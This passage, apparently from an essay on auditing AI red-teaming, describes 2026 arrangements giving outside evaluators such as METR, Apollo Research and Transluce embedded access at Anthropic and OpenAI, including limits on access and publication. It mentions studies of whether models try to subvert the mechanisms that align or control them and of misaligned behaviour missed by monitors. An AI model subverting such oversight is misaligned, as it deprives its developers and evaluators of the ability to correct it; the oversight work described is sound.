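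Too little access is the greater problem when a search fails. An outside attacker can open many accounts and keep trying for months. If the auditor has one account and two weeks, a failed search is very little evidence about what such an attacker could do. The auditor also needs a copy of the system that the developer has agreed not to change for step 1, and the developer's old attacks for step 2.

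Until recently, few outsiders had anything like this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The stated aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners who work inside large banks.

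A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The other three will look for failures that OpenAI may have missed, which is closer to the audit described here.

| Arrangement | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
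| METR at Anthropic | Not stated | Internal tools, much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can redact certain kinds of information but can't veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many past transcripts | As for Apollo Research, and no results on internal-only models |

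Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists four claims for the team to assess, including that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion. This is a coverage claim like the one in the worked example, and a new test that elicited subversion would refute it in the same way.

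METR's work at OpenAI may come closest to searching for a new best response. According to the same description, METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, it can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. METR is studying the model's own behaviour rather than its resistance to outside attackers, but the same reasoning about successful and failed searches applies.

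OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to that. Transluce can use some of its own tools and request more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers of an audit need to know this because a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence if the developer refused access to the main filter than if it granted every request.

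In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read the company's internal messages. Only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. In an audit of red-teaming, employees may know which attacks the red team tried briefly and abandoned, which no payoff table would record. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

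An auditor with good access may still be unable to show readers the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

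A red-teaming audit might suffer less from such redactions, because the auditor could publish the number of attempts, the success rates, the budget and the judge's error rates without revealing any attacks. Readers would still have to trust that the frozen system was the one in use and that the successes were real. A second evaluator with the same access could check both by rerunning the attack.

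The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. Under Transluce's terms, an auditor who found a 12% attack on a model that OpenAI used only internally could not publish the result, but the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
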